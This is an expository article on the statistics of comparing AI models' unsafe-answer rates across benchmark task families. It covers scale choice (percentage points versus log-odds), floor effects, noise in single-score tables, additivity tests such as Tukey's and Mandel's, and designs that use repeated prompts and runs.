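# Measuring whether safety gaps between AI models vary across task families: single-score tables and repeated cells

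## What it means for a safety gap to vary across task families

Developers and outside evaluators test the safety of AI language models by giving them fixed sets of prompts and counting the answers that are harmful, biased or false. A task family is a group of prompts meant to test the same kind of behaviour. For example, one family might contain questions that invite a stereotyped answer, and another might contain requests for malicious software. Evaluators usually publish the results as a table with a row for each model and a column for each family. Readers who compare the rows may conclude that one model's lead is much bigger on some families than on others. That conclusion is harder to support than it looks, because the scores are noisy and because two gaps between percentages can be equal by one reasonable measure and very unequal by another.

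### A table of two models and two families

Each cell of the table covers one model on one task family. It gives the unsafe rate, which is the share of the model's answers in that family that a judge (a person, a program or another AI model) labels unsafe. Here is an invented example.

| | Bias questions | Malware requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2% | 20% |
| Model B | 4% | 33.8% |
| Safety gap (B minus A) | 2 points | 13.8 points |

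The bottom row gives the safety gap, the difference in unsafe rate between two models on the same family. The term also covers the difference for one model under two conditions, such as with and without a safety instruction. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation FAR.AI, defines the term differently, as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them.

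The gap differs between the two families by 13.8 − 2 = 11.8 percentage points. This difference of differences is the standard measure of interaction in a two-by-two table. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, write it as p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀, where the first subscript is the level of one factor and the second is the level of the other. With model B and malware requests as the "1" levels, this gives 33.8 − 4 − 20 + 2 = 11.8. A result of zero would mean that B trails A by the same number of points in both families.

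Larger tables need a separate interaction for each cell. It is the actual rate minus the sum of the overall mean, the model's average effect and the family's average effect. The overall mean in this example is 14.95%. Model A averages 11%, which is 3.95 points below that mean, and the bias questions average 3%, which is 11.95 points below it. The predicted unsafe rate for model A on bias questions is therefore −0.95%. The actual rate is 2%, so the interaction in that cell is 2.95 points. It has the same size in the other three cells, with alternating signs, and four times 2.95 equals the 11.8-point difference between the two gaps. In a table of any size, the interaction is zero in every cell exactly when every pair of models has the same gap in all families.

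The predicted negative unsafe rate is a warning, because rates cannot go below zero. Model B's unsafe rate on bias questions was only 4%, so model A could not have beaten it there by the average gap of 7.9 points.

So far we have treated the four rates as exact. In practice, a measured rate changes when an evaluator runs the model again, chooses different prompts, rewords them or has the answers scored again. Each additional measurement of this kind within a cell is called a repeat. Without repeats or some other measure of the noise, a reader can't tell from the table how much of the 11.8 points is due to chance.

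### Gaps that change size and gaps that change sign

In the invented table, model A is safer in both families and only the size of its lead changes, but which model is safer can also change from one family to another. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six leading models on several public benchmarks, including BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias, and TruthfulQA, which uses questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions. In one part of the study, each model answered 300 questions from each benchmark. If every wrong answer counts as unsafe, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had an unsafe rate of 8.0% on BBQ, 3.3 points lower than Mistral Large 2's 11.3%. On TruthfulQA, Llama 4's rate was 31.0%, 14.7 points higher than Mistral's 16.3%.

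These figures are good evidence that the gap varies between the two benchmarks, but rather poor evidence that it changes sign. The two gaps differ by 18 points, which is more than four times the standard error of that difference (the typical size of its chance error). A change of sign requires both gaps to be convincingly different from zero, in opposite directions. The TruthfulQA gap is more than four standard errors from zero. With 300 answers per cell, the standard error of the BBQ gap is about 2.4 points if the answers are independent, so Llama 4's 3.3-point lead is weak evidence that it is really the better model on that benchmark.

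Which kind of variation matters depends on the decision. A company choosing a model for a coding assistant that will receive some requests for malware needs to know the safety gap on malware requests and can ignore the other task families. If the gap varies across families only in size, a company that relies on the table average will still choose the safer model, but it may misjudge how much safer that model is and whether the difference is worth a higher price. If the gap changes sign, the company can end up choosing the less safe model for malware requests.

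The same distinction matters for a composite safety score, which averages the families into one number per model. If one model leads in every family, it leads in every weighted average too, and the weights affect only the margin. In the invented table, model A always leads, by 2 to 13.8 points depending on the weights. With Llama 4 and Mistral, the leader itself depends on the weights. Llama 4 leads only if BBQ makes up more than about 82% of the score, and few people would have a principled reason to choose 85% over 80%.

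Composite scores can also hide changes within one model. Gringras ran each model with a critic, a second call to the same model that reviews the first answer and may prompt a revision. For DeepSeek V3.2, the critic raised accuracy on TruthfulQA by 9.7 points and lowered it on BBQ by 9.6. Pooled over all four safety benchmarks in the study, the change was +0.6 points, which looks like no effect. Gringras proposes a reporting format for model documentation that lists the rates separately and deliberately omits a composite index.

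### Percentage points and log-odds

Whether the safety gap in the invented table varies across task families depends on how one measures the gap. The 11.8-point interaction looks large, but it is measured in percentage points, which are only one option.

The odds of an unsafe answer are the unsafe rate divided by the safe rate. On bias questions, model A's odds are 2/98, or 0.0204, and model B's are 4/96, or 0.0417. Dividing B's odds by A's gives an odds ratio of 2.04. On malware requests, A's odds are 20/80, or 0.25, and B's are 33.8/66.2, or 0.511, so the odds ratio is also 2.04. Statisticians usually work with the natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, because it turns ratios into differences. Log-odds are zero at a rate of 50%, negative below it and positive above it, with no limit in either direction. Model B's log-odds are 0.71 higher than model A's in both families, so there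 is no interaction on this scale.

| Measure of the gap | Bias questions | Malware requests |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | 2.0 | 13.8 |
| Ratio of unsafe rates | 2.00 | 1.69 |
| Odds ratio | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The ratio of unsafe rates gives a third result, that model B is relatively worse on the *bias* questions. This reverses if we compare safe rates instead, because B's safe rate is 98% of A's on bias questions but only 83% of A's on malware requests. By contrast, switching from unsafe to safe answers only flips the sign of a difference in points or in log-odds.

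This also happens with other numbers. VanderWeele and Knol point out that if two factors both affect an outcome and don't interact on the difference scale, they must interact on the ratio scale, and the reverse. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, make the same point about medical trials with yes-or-no outcomes. Models differ in their average safety and families differ in difficulty, so some scale will nearly always show an interaction. Readers therefore learn very little from the statement that "the gap varies across families" unless they also know the scale.

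Changing the measurement scale can remove some differences in the safety gap between task families, but not a change of sign. In *On interpretation of interactions*, the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus (1978) argued that when memory experiments measure the probability of a correct response, the meaning of such an interaction depends on how that probability maps onto the underlying quantity of interest. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) calls an interaction removable when a change of scale can make it disappear, and noncrossover interactions are of this kind. If model A has the lower unsafe rate in one family and model B in the other, any rescaling that keeps higher rates above lower ones will preserve that pattern. Such a rescaling also cannot equalise the gaps if A has the lower rate in both families, but malware requests are the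 worse family for A and bias questions are the worse family for B. In a two-by-two table where the same model has the lower rate in both families and the same family is worse for both models, some such rescaling can always equalise the gaps.

### Why gaps shrink near 0% and 100%

The same shift in log-odds changes a rate by fewer percentage points when the rate starts near 0% or 100% than when it starts near 50%. The table below shows the effect of a 0.71 shift in log-odds on five starting rates.

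| Unsafe rate of the safer model | Unsafe rate after the shift | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4.0% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 33.8% | 13.8 |
| 50% | 67.1% | 17.1 |
| 80% | 89.1% | 9.1 |
| 98% | 99.0% | 1.0 |

For small shifts the gap is roughly p(1 − p) times the shift, where p is the starting rate. That factor is 0.25 at a rate of 50% and about 0.02 at 2%, so the same shift shows up as a gap some thirteen times smaller. The squeeze at the bottom is a floor effect and the squeeze at the top a ceiling effect. Current models have low unsafe rates on many older benchmarks, so the floor is the usual trouble. (In tables that report safe rates the same scores crowd against the ceiling.)

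Gringras reports a real example in which five models answered the same 60 BBQ questions in two formats, with and without the answer options shown, giving 120 answers per model in each format. With the options shown, unsafe rates ranged from 3.3% to 10.0%, a spread of 6.7 points. Without them, the rates ranged from zero to 2.5%, a difference of three answers out of 120. The two formats were also scored differently, so the floor at zero may not be the only reason the spread narrowed. But when a family's unsafe rates are this close to zero, there is hardly any room for a gap in points, whatever the models' underlying tendencies.

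Using log-odds does not solve the problem in such a cell, because two of the five models gave no unsafe answers without the options, and the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. Analysts commonly avoid this by adding half an answer to each count, which puts the odds ratio between Llama 4 (three unsafe answers) and DeepSeek (none) at 7.2. Adding a tenth of an answer instead makes it 32, and we can't tell from the data which figure is closer to the true ratio.

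Log-odds have a subtler problem when prompts within a family have different unsafe rates. Suppose model A answers half the prompts in a family unsafely 2% of the time and the other half 98% of the time, so its overall unsafe rate is 50%. If model B has 2.04 times the odds of an unsafe answer on every prompt, its rates on the two halves are 4% and 99%, which average to 51.5%. The odds ratio for the whole cell is then only 1.06. If model A's unsafe rate were 50% on every prompt, the cell's odds ratio would be 2.04. Two families can therefore differ in their cell-level odds ratios just because one mixes prompts with very low and very high unsafe rates and the other does not.

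### Which scale suits which question

Percentage points suit decisions about consequences. If real requests resemble the test prompts, replacing model B with model A prevents 200 unsafe answers in every 10,000 bias questions and 1,380 in every 10,000 malware requests. An operator who can switch models for only one of these uses should compare those counts, weighted by how much harm each kind of answer does, because the odds ratios are equal and can't guide the choice.

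VanderWeele and Knol make the case with figures on lung cancer. Without asbestos exposure, the risk was 0.11% for non-smokers and 0.95% for smokers; with exposure, it was 0.67% and 4.50%. Smoking multiplied the risk by 8.6 without exposure and by 6.7 with it, so judging by the ratios, smoking appears to matter less among people exposed to asbestos. But smoking added 0.84 percentage points to the risk without exposure and 3.83 with it. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would therefore save more lives, and relying on the ratios would lead to the wrong choice.

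Log-odds are the better starting point for questions about the models themselves, such as whether a round of safety training worked as well against malware requests as against biased answers. For these questions, the floor on rates distorts the comparison. A 2-point improvement in one family and a 13.8-point improvement in another don't show that the training generalised badly, since one uniform shift in tendency could produce both. But log-odds assume a particular S-shaped curve relating tendencies to rates, and other curves are equally defensible. On the probit scale, which uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic, the gaps in the invented table are 0.30 and 0.42, so some of the interaction returns.

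One table can serve both purposes, so evaluators should report gaps in points and in log-odds, with the raw counts. In medicine, *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, a systematic review of randomised trials in leading journals, found that over 80% reported differences in treatment effect between groups only on a relative scale. Safety tables, by contrast, tend to give only percentages, but a reader who has the counts can work out the odds.

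## What a table with one score per cell can and cannot show

Whichever scale an evaluator chooses, the gaps in a published table also contain noise. Statisticians write each score as a sum of five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + family effect + interaction + noise

The score of model i on task family j is yᵢⱼ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ. The model effects αᵢ sum to zero, as do the family effects βⱼ, and the interactions γᵢⱼ sum to zero along every row and column. The noise εᵢⱼ has mean zero and variance σ², and it includes everything that would change if the evaluator measured the cell again.

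### Interaction and noise enter only as a sum

In a single-score table, each interaction appears in only one number, which also contains the cell's noise. Suppose a model's unsafe rate on fraud requests is 5 points higher than its own average and the family's average would predict. The interaction could be 5 points and the noise 0, the interaction 0 and the noise 5, or the interaction 12 and the noise −7. Mandel (1971), in *A New Analysis of Variance Model for Non-additive Data*, warned that part of the interaction term in such a table "may be just random error".

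A table of four models and five families has 20 scores. Estimating the overall mean uses one of them, the model effects three, the family effects four and the interactions twelve. That leaves no scores for estimating the noise, which therefore has zero degrees of freedom. Kharrati-Kopaei, Shenavari and Haghbin (2023), in *combinIT*, call this the main problem with such tables, because it rules out the usual tests of any effect unless the analyst makes a further assumption.

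What an analyst can calculate is the residual in each cell, the part of the score that the averages leave unexplained. The residual mean square is the sum of the squared residuals divided by (m − 1)(f − 1), where m is the number of models and f the number of families. Its expected value, as given in LibreTexts' *Two-Factor ANOVA model with n = 1 (no replication)*, is

σ² + Σγᵢⱼ² / ((m − 1)(f − 1)),

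or the noise variance plus the interaction variance. Here is an invented table of unsafe rates in percent, with the residuals in brackets.

| | Bias | Misconceptions | Self-harm | Fraud | Malware | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 11 (+3) | 11 (−5) | 24 (+1) | 32 (+4) | 32 (−3) | 22 |
| Model B | 10 (−4) | 24 (+2) | 34 (+5) | 33 (−1) | 39 (−2) | 28 |
| Model C | 21 (+2) | 26 (−1) | 33 (−1) | 35 (−4) | 50 (+4) | 33 |
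| Model D | 22 (−1) | 35 (+4) | 33 (−5) | 44 (+1) | 51 (+1) | 37 |
| Mean | 16 | 24 | 31 | 36 | 43 | 30 |

The squared residuals add up to 192, and dividing by 12 gives a residual mean square of 16 squared points. Noise with a standard deviation of 4 points and no interaction would explain this, because 4² = 16. So would noise with a standard deviation of 1 point and interactions with a standard deviation of 3.9 points, because 1² + 3.9² ≈ 16. If the interactions are scattered like draws from a normal distribution, each possible table has the same probability under both explanations, so no calculation on these 20 numbers can favour one over the other. Repeating the whole evaluation could distinguish them, because the new residuals would be unrelated to the old ones if they were pure noise, but nearly the same if they were mostly interaction.

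Readers need to know whether a change in the safety gap between families is real or noise. Model B's unsafe rate is 1 point lower than model A's on bias questions and 13 points higher on misconceptions, so the gap changes by 14 points. Because this comparison uses four cells, its standard error is twice the noise in one cell. If the noise is 4 points, the standard error is 8 and the change is unremarkable. The table allows 60 such comparisons (six pairs of models times ten pairs of families), and about five would be at least that large by chance alone. If the noise is 1 point, the standard error is 2 and the change is seven standard errors from zero.

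The table does limit how large the interaction can be. With 12 degrees of freedom, a 95% confidence interval for the combined standard deviation of interaction and noise runs from 2.9 to 6.6 points, so a typical interaction of 10 points is very unlikely. A single-score table is therefore better evidence for a constant gap than for a varying one. If all the residuals are tiny, the interactions are almost certainly tiny too, since otherwise the noise would have to cancel them in cell after cell. Large residuals could come from either interaction or noise.

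In many fields, researchers can do little about having only one score per cell. *Modification of Tukey's Additivity Test* (Šimeček and Šimečková, 2012) gives the example of a student, whom it makes no sense to ask the same question twice. An evaluator can, however, run a language model again on the same prompt, and the model will have no memory of the first attempt.

### The repeats inside a published percentage

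An unsafe rate is usually an average over many prompts, so a reader who knows how many can roughly estimate the noise in each cell, which the argument above treats as unknown. In *Interpretation of Interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) call this implicit replication. The analyst has no repeated measurements, but can get the precision of each estimate from a reasoned assumption that the counts follow a binomial distribution.

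Suppose we draw a prompt at random from the family, run the model once, and record 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. If p is the probability of a 1, the mean of this score is p. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, the mean of its square is also p, so its variance is p − p² = p(1 − p). The average of N independent scores has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, and its standard error is the square root of that. At an unsafe rate of 30%, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points with 100 prompts and 1.0 point with 2,000. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends that developers print the standard error and the number of questions next to every score.

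This formula describes the noise from drawing new prompts and running each one once. Some readers care only about the particular prompts in the benchmark, and for them the only noise is the run-to-run kind. Let prompt i have its own probability pᵢ of an unsafe answer. One run of that prompt has a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Averaged over the prompts, this equals p(1 − p) − V, where V is the variance of the pᵢ across prompts. The run-to-run variance of the whole cell is therefore

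(p(1 − p) − V) / N.

V can't be negative, so p(1 − p)/N is an upper bound on run-to-run noise for a fixed set of prompts if the runs are independent.

Run-to-run noise equals the bound when every prompt has the same unsafe rate, and falls further below it as the rates spread out. Miller works out a case in which the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. V is then 1/12 and the average run-to-run variance is 1/6, two thirds of the bound. In the earlier example of a family split evenly between prompts with unsafe rates of 2% and 98%, run-to-run noise is only 8% of the bound.

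The 20 scores in the invented table do not show whether the residuals come from noise or from an interaction, but readers can tell these apart if the evaluator also publishes N, the number of prompts per cell. If every cell used 100 prompts, the average of p(1 − p)/N over the 20 cells is 19.7 squared points. That is more than the residual mean square of 16, so noise is enough to explain all the residual variation. If every cell used 2,000 prompts, the average is only 1.0, which leaves about 15 for the interaction. The sum of squared residuals is then about 195 times the noise variance, compared with about 12 times if noise were the only source.

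### Shared and related prompts

All this assumes that each cell has its own independently drawn prompts. Evaluators normally give every model the same prompts, which makes the gaps more precise than the formula suggests. If a family contains unusually hard prompts, all the models do worse on it, and that drop becomes part of the family effect. For two models on shared prompts, Miller subtracts twice the covariance between their scores from the variance the gap would have if the prompts were independent.

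Comparing two models on the same questions can greatly reduce the noise in the difference between their scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the variance of this difference on a question is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy. That is half what it would be if each model answered different questions. One of Wang's examples is two models that each get about half the questions right on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions. Their scores would have to differ by about 11 points for a significant result if the analyst ignores the fact that they answered the same questions, and by about 8 if the analyst takes it into account. Averaging over many runs as well lowers this to between 2 and 4.

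For a whole table, the noise in the residual mean square is the average variance of a cell minus the average covariance between models in the same family. So p(1 − p)/N is still an upper bound on the noise if the models tend to fail on the same prompts, but it may be a loose one. By Wang's rule of thumb, noise would contribute about 9.9 squared points to the invented table with 100 prompts per cell, rather than 19.7. The observed 16 is then 1.6 times the noise, and chance would produce a ratio that high about 8% of the time. Noise may therefore not explain all of the residual variation, but the evidence for something more is weak. Wang's data also come entirely from tests of correct answers, so the rule may not hold for unsafe rates. If evaluators publish the individual scores for each prompt, readers can calculate the covariance directly instead of guessing it.

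Related prompts have the opposite effect. Benchmarks often include several prompts written from one template, or one prompt translated into several languages, and a model that fails on one version tends to fail on the others. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models with and without adjusting for these clusters.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
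|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H (reading comprehension) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

A standard error three times as large means a variance nine times as large. If the 2,000 prompts per cell in the invented table were as clustered as DROP's questions, the noise could be about 9 squared points instead of 1, which would cut the estimated interaction variance from 15 to 7. With clustered prompts, p(1 − p)/N is therefore no longer an upper bound on the noise when generalising to new prompts. It is still an upper bound on run-to-run noise for a fixed set of prompts, because separate runs of two similar prompts are still independent.

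Clusters and shared prompts can also offset each other. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach to more than two models, using a statistical model in which each cluster raises or lowers every model's score by the same amount. Such an effect cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. A template that lowers only one model's score still changes the gaps, and a reader who has only the percentages can't tell how often that happens.

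The binomial formula leaves out anything that affects all the answers in a cell at once. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) splits the variance of a score into nine components, including one for prompt wording and one for how particular models respond to particular wordings. If one standard instruction precedes every prompt in a benchmark, its effect does not shrink as N grows. If that instruction happens to suit model A and a differently worded one in another benchmark suits model B, the table will show an interaction that 100,000 more prompts would not remove, though rewording an instruction might.

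When N is known and the prompts are not heavily clustered, a residual mean square far above p(1 − p)/N is decent evidence that the gaps vary. They may still vary because of the wording rather than the kind of safety behaviour. When the models shared their prompts, a residual mean square near or below this bound is very weak evidence either way.

### Tukey's test, and why a floor can trigger it

If the table doesn't report N, an analyst has to assume something about the interaction. The oldest approach is a test that the statistician John Tukey published in 1949. It assumes that the interaction in each cell is proportional to the product of the model effect and the family effect, so that γᵢⱼ = kαᵢβⱼ. This replaces the twelve unknown interactions of a four-by-five table with the single unknown k and leaves eleven degrees of freedom for estimating the noise.

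The analyst first estimates each model effect (the model's mean minus the overall mean) and each family effect in the same way. The part of the residual variation that fits the product pattern is

T = (Σ αᵢβⱼyᵢⱼ)² / (Σαᵢ² × Σβⱼ²),

where the first sum runs over all cells. If R is the sum of the squared residuals, the test statistic is

F = T / ((R − T) / (mf − m − f)).

If there is no interaction and the noise is normal with the same variance in every cell, F follows an F distribution with 1 and mf − m − f degrees of freedom. The second number is zero for a two-by-two table, so the test can't be used on one.

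Suppose that in every family, model B's odds of an unsafe answer are twice model A's, and model C's are four times model A's. These are the exact unsafe rates in percent, apart from rounding.

| | Bias | Fraud | Malware | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 10.7 |
| Model B | 3.9 | 18.2 | 33.3 | 18.5 |
| Model C | 7.5 | 30.8 | 50.0 | 29.4 |
| Mean | 4.5 | 19.7 | 34.4 | 19.5 |

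The first sum is 3,462, the squared model effects add up to 177.8, and the squared family effects add up to 449.0, so T = 3,462² / (177.8 × 449.0) = 150.2. The squared residuals add up to 153.8, so the product pattern accounts for all but 3.6 of this total. The remainder has 9 − 3 − 3 = 3 degrees of freedom, which gives an F of about 125, above the 5% significance threshold of 10.1. The p-value is about 0.0015.

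Model C trails model A by 5.5 percentage points on bias questions, 20.8 on fraud and 30.0 on malware. These gaps grow with the family average, which is the product pattern that Tukey's test was built to detect. The test correctly detects that the gaps differ in percentage points, but on the log-odds scale they are equal across families, and the whole pattern comes from the floor at zero. A ceiling has the same effect on a table of safe rates, except that k becomes negative because the gaps shrink as the family average rises.

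The obvious precaution is to repeat the test on log-odds. If the result is no longer significant, a floor or ceiling effect is enough to explain the original finding. Some statisticians instead use the test to choose a scale, searching for the one on which Tukey's F is smallest. Berrington de González and Cox would caution against adopting a scale nobody can interpret just to remove the interaction.

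Small tables have the opposite problem, because the test can hardly ever reach significance. LibreTexts applies it to car insurance premiums in six cities, arranged as three city sizes by two regions. The product pattern accounts for 87% of the squared residuals and F is 6.8, but with one degree of freedom for the remainder, the threshold for significance is 161.4 and the p-value is 0.23. LibreTexts correctly concludes that there is "no significant interaction", but a table this small could hardly have given any other result.

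### Mandel's slopes and hidden groups

John Mandel relaxed Tukey's assumption in 1961. In his version, each row has its own slope, so γᵢⱼ = θᵢβⱼ, and θᵢ need not be related to the model's average. In the table of three models above, the slopes are 0.60, 0.98 and 1.42. When the family average rises by 10 points, model A's unsafe rate rises by 6 and model C's by 14. The test compares the variation due to unequal slopes with the remainder, on m − 1 and (m − 1)(f − 2) degrees of freedom. A floor can make this test significant, as it can Tukey's, and it does so in this table (F = 48, p = 0.02).

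Mandel's 1971 paper goes further and writes the interaction as a sum of several products, each a pattern across the rows times a pattern across the columns. The analyst keeps the one or two largest products and treats the rest as noise. His example is the density of mixtures of alcohol and water at six concentrations and seven temperatures. After he removed two products, the remaining variation had a standard deviation of about six millionths, which is believable as measurement error because the densities were recorded to six decimal places and the last was doubtful. Density changes smoothly with temperature and concentration, but there is no similar reason to expect a smooth pattern across bias questions, fraud and malware. The analyst also decides how many products to keep, which determines how much of the table counts as noise. Keeping every product (a four-by-five table has three) would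 fit the scores perfectly and leave no estimate of the noise.

A more recent method suits safety tables better. In *A method for detecting hidden additivity in two-factor unreplicated experiments*, Franck, Nielsen and Osborne (2013) assume that the rows fall into two or more groups, and that the gap between two rows can vary across columns only if the rows are in different groups. If the rows are language models, the groups might be models from two developers, or models trained with two safety methods. Models in the same group then act as rough repeats of one another.

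Their test tries every way of splitting the rows into two groups, calculates an F statistic for the interaction between groups and columns for each split, and takes the largest. Four rows can be split in seven ways, so the analyst multiplies the p-value by seven to account for the search. Metzger and Franck (2019), in *Detection of latent heteroscedasticity and group-based regression effects in linear models*, use a table of a genetic signal in one normal and one tumour sample from each of six dogs with lymphoma. The difference between the samples is −0.11, −0.12 and −0.04 in three dogs, and +0.67, +0.61 and +0.62 in the other three. Although there is only one measurement per cell, these differences are hard to explain as noise around a common value. Metzger and Franck calculate the probability of each possible grouping by Bayesian methods, so their result depends on the candidate models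 and the starting probabilities as well as the data.

Searching for hidden groups can still mislead. Franck and Osborne (2016), in *Exploring Interaction Effects in Two-Factor Studies using the hiddenf Package in R*, picked eight of 5,899 tables from the study of dogs because they appeared to show hidden groups. All eight had p-values of 0.0007 or less, but chance alone would give about four p-values that low among 5,899 tables.

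Another of their examples is laid out like a safety table, with four rows, five columns and a proportion in each cell. It gives the share of bacteria samples that belonged to one strain at four turkey processing plants over five years. The tests give conflicting results for this table.

| Test | p-value |
|---|---|
| Tukey | 0.71 |
| Mandel, slopes by plant | 0.95 |
| Hidden groups of plants | 0.033 |
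| Hidden groups of years | 0.87 |

The share peaked in the third year in two of the plants and in the fourth year in the other two. Neither Tukey's nor Mandel's formula can describe that pattern, so the disagreement isn't a contradiction. Still, of the eight p-values Franck and Osborne report for this table, only one, 0.033, is below 0.05. Multiplying it by eight to correct for the number of tests gives 0.26, which is weak evidence. An evaluator who chooses the groups before looking at the scores, for example by developer, avoids searching for them and needs no such correction.

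### Interactions that the tests miss

The invented table of four models and five families has a residual mean square of 16 squared points. Tukey's test gives F = 0.05 and Mandel's gives F = 0.04, neither of which is close to significant. The best split of the models into two groups gives F = 1.4, which is also unremarkable. But if each cell used 2,000 unclustered prompts, about 15 of the 16 squared points are real interaction. All three F values would be the same if the residuals were nearly all noise.

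Šimeček and Šimečková measured how often this kind of failure happens. They simulated 10,000 tables for each setting, with 10 rows, either 10 or 50 columns, and a noise variance of 1. The interaction followed Tukey's product pattern in half of the settings, and in the other half they multiplied the row effects by random column values unrelated to the column averages. Tukey's and Mandel's tests did best on the product pattern when the interaction was weak and the table small. On the other pattern, they failed to detect even very strong interactions in tables with 50 columns. Rasch, Rusch and colleagues (2009), in *Tests of additivity in mixed and fixed effect two-way ANOVA models*, report the same result, writing that the two tests "completely failed".

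The tests missed the simulated interaction for two reasons. Both examine only variation that lines up with the column averages, and the interaction did not. The missed interaction also ends up in the remainder, which the tests use as their estimate of noise, so a stronger interaction also increases the noise estimate it is compared against. In a safety table, the tests could therefore detect a model that does worse in all the families that are hard for every model, but they would probably miss a model with a particular weakness for fraud requests if fraud is a family of medium difficulty.

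Other tests look for any single dominant pattern in the residuals, whether or not it follows the averages, and they did much better on the unrelated pattern. Šimeček and Šimečková modified Tukey's test so that it re-estimates the row and column effects together with k. The modified test kept nearly all of the original's power on the product pattern and had much more on the unrelated one. Its false alarm rate was slightly too high in small tables, about 6% instead of 5%, which Šimeček and Šimečková correct by simulation. Kharrati-Kopaei and colleagues combine six tests into one, arguing that no single test can detect every pattern with high power.

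But all of these methods rely on the interaction having a pattern, and even the "unrelated" interaction in the simulations had a simple one, with a single set of column values behind it. If each model instead has its own unconnected strengths and weaknesses, scattered over the families like independent normal draws, the interaction has the same distribution as noise. A test with a 5% false alarm rate will then detect the interaction 5% of the time, however large the interaction is and however the test is built. Random assignment does not help, because there is no randomisation test for interaction in a table without repeats.

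Unsafe rates also violate the assumption of equal, normal noise. Rasch and colleagues tried five tests on simulated yes-or-no answers, one per cell, with effects perfectly additive in log-odds. They found none of the tests reliable and recommend none for such data. Rates averaged over hundreds of prompts are closer to normal, but their noise still varies from cell to cell. At the same N, the binomial variance of a 2% unsafe rate is less than a tenth of the variance at 30%. One of the six tests in the combined package splits the rows into two sets and indicates an interaction if the residuals in one set are much larger than in the other. In a table with some very safe models and some fairly unsafe ones, unequal noise could produce that result without any interaction.

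## Estimating the interaction from repeated cells

An evaluator who measures each cell several times no longer has to assume that the interaction follows a pattern, because the spread among the repeats gives a separate estimate of the noise. How useful that estimate is depends on what the evaluator repeated. An evaluator can get fifty answers by running one malware request fifty times or by running fifty different malware requests once each. Treating fifty answers to the same request as if they came from different requests can make the evaluator find a large interaction where there is none.

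### What each kind of repeat varies

| What the evaluator repeats | What changes | Claim the repeats support |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt, run again | The model's partly random choice of words | The size of the gap on these exact prompts |
| The same request, reworded | The phrasing | The size of the gap on these requests, however users phrase them |
| A new prompt from the family | The request itself | The size of the gap on the family |
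| The same answer, scored again | The judge's label | Whether the gap depends on the judge |

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), names two of these targets. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all questions of the same kind. More runs of the same questions can remove all the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, but not about generalized accuracy, because the estimate also depends on which questions happened to be in the benchmark.

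Wording can affect scores a great deal. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 how often the word "mango" appeared in random lists of 20 items. It was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when the list came first. With the question first, changing the items from mangoes and peaches to airedales and aspidistras lowered accuracy to 29.6%. Each figure comes from 500 trials, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points. That margin covers new lists of the same items with the same wording, but it doesn't cover counting in general. GPT-4 is long out of date, but tests of newer models can have the same design problem.

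A rewording counts as a repeat only if it changes nothing else about the measurement. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* requires the variants to share the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. Turning an open question into a multiple-choice one would not qualify, because it changes the answer format.

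Scoring the same answer again adds no information about how the model behaves on other occasions. Rescoring by the same judge shows how consistent that judge is, and a second judge can also reveal a bias for or against particular models. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) includes a separate term for such biases and shows that adding judges reduces it, while adding prompts does not. If one judge scores the whole table and is unusually harsh on one model's style of answer in the fraud family, the result looks exactly like an interaction, however many prompts and runs there are.

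Evaluators can combine several kinds of repeat. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026), which studies systems that retrieve evidence before answering, uses an audit of 96 questions with two complete runs per question and five readings of each fixed packet of evidence. Claims about task families require repeats with new prompts, which the next design combines with repeated runs.

### Three mean squares

Suppose m models each answer K prompts in each of f families, and the evaluator runs each prompt R times per model. Every prompt belongs to only one family, so prompts are nested in families. Every model gets every prompt, so prompts are crossed with models. University of Idaho's *Treatment Designs with Nested or Nested and Crossed Factors* gives the general form of this layout, the nested factorial design. The score of model i on run r of prompt k in family j is

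yᵢⱼₖᵣ = μ + αᵢ + βⱼ + γᵢⱼ + πₖ₍ⱼ₎ + δᵢₖ₍ⱼ₎ + εᵢⱼₖᵣ.

The first four terms are the overall mean, the model effect, the family effect and the interaction, as in a single-score table. The other three replace the single noise term. The prompt effect π raises or lowers every model's score on a prompt equally, so it cancels out of every gap. The term δ, with variance σ²(model×prompt), is model-by-prompt variation, such as one model doing unusually badly on a particular prompt. The last term is run-to-run noise, with variance σ²(run). Each of these variances is a variance component, the part of the spread in scores that comes from one source.

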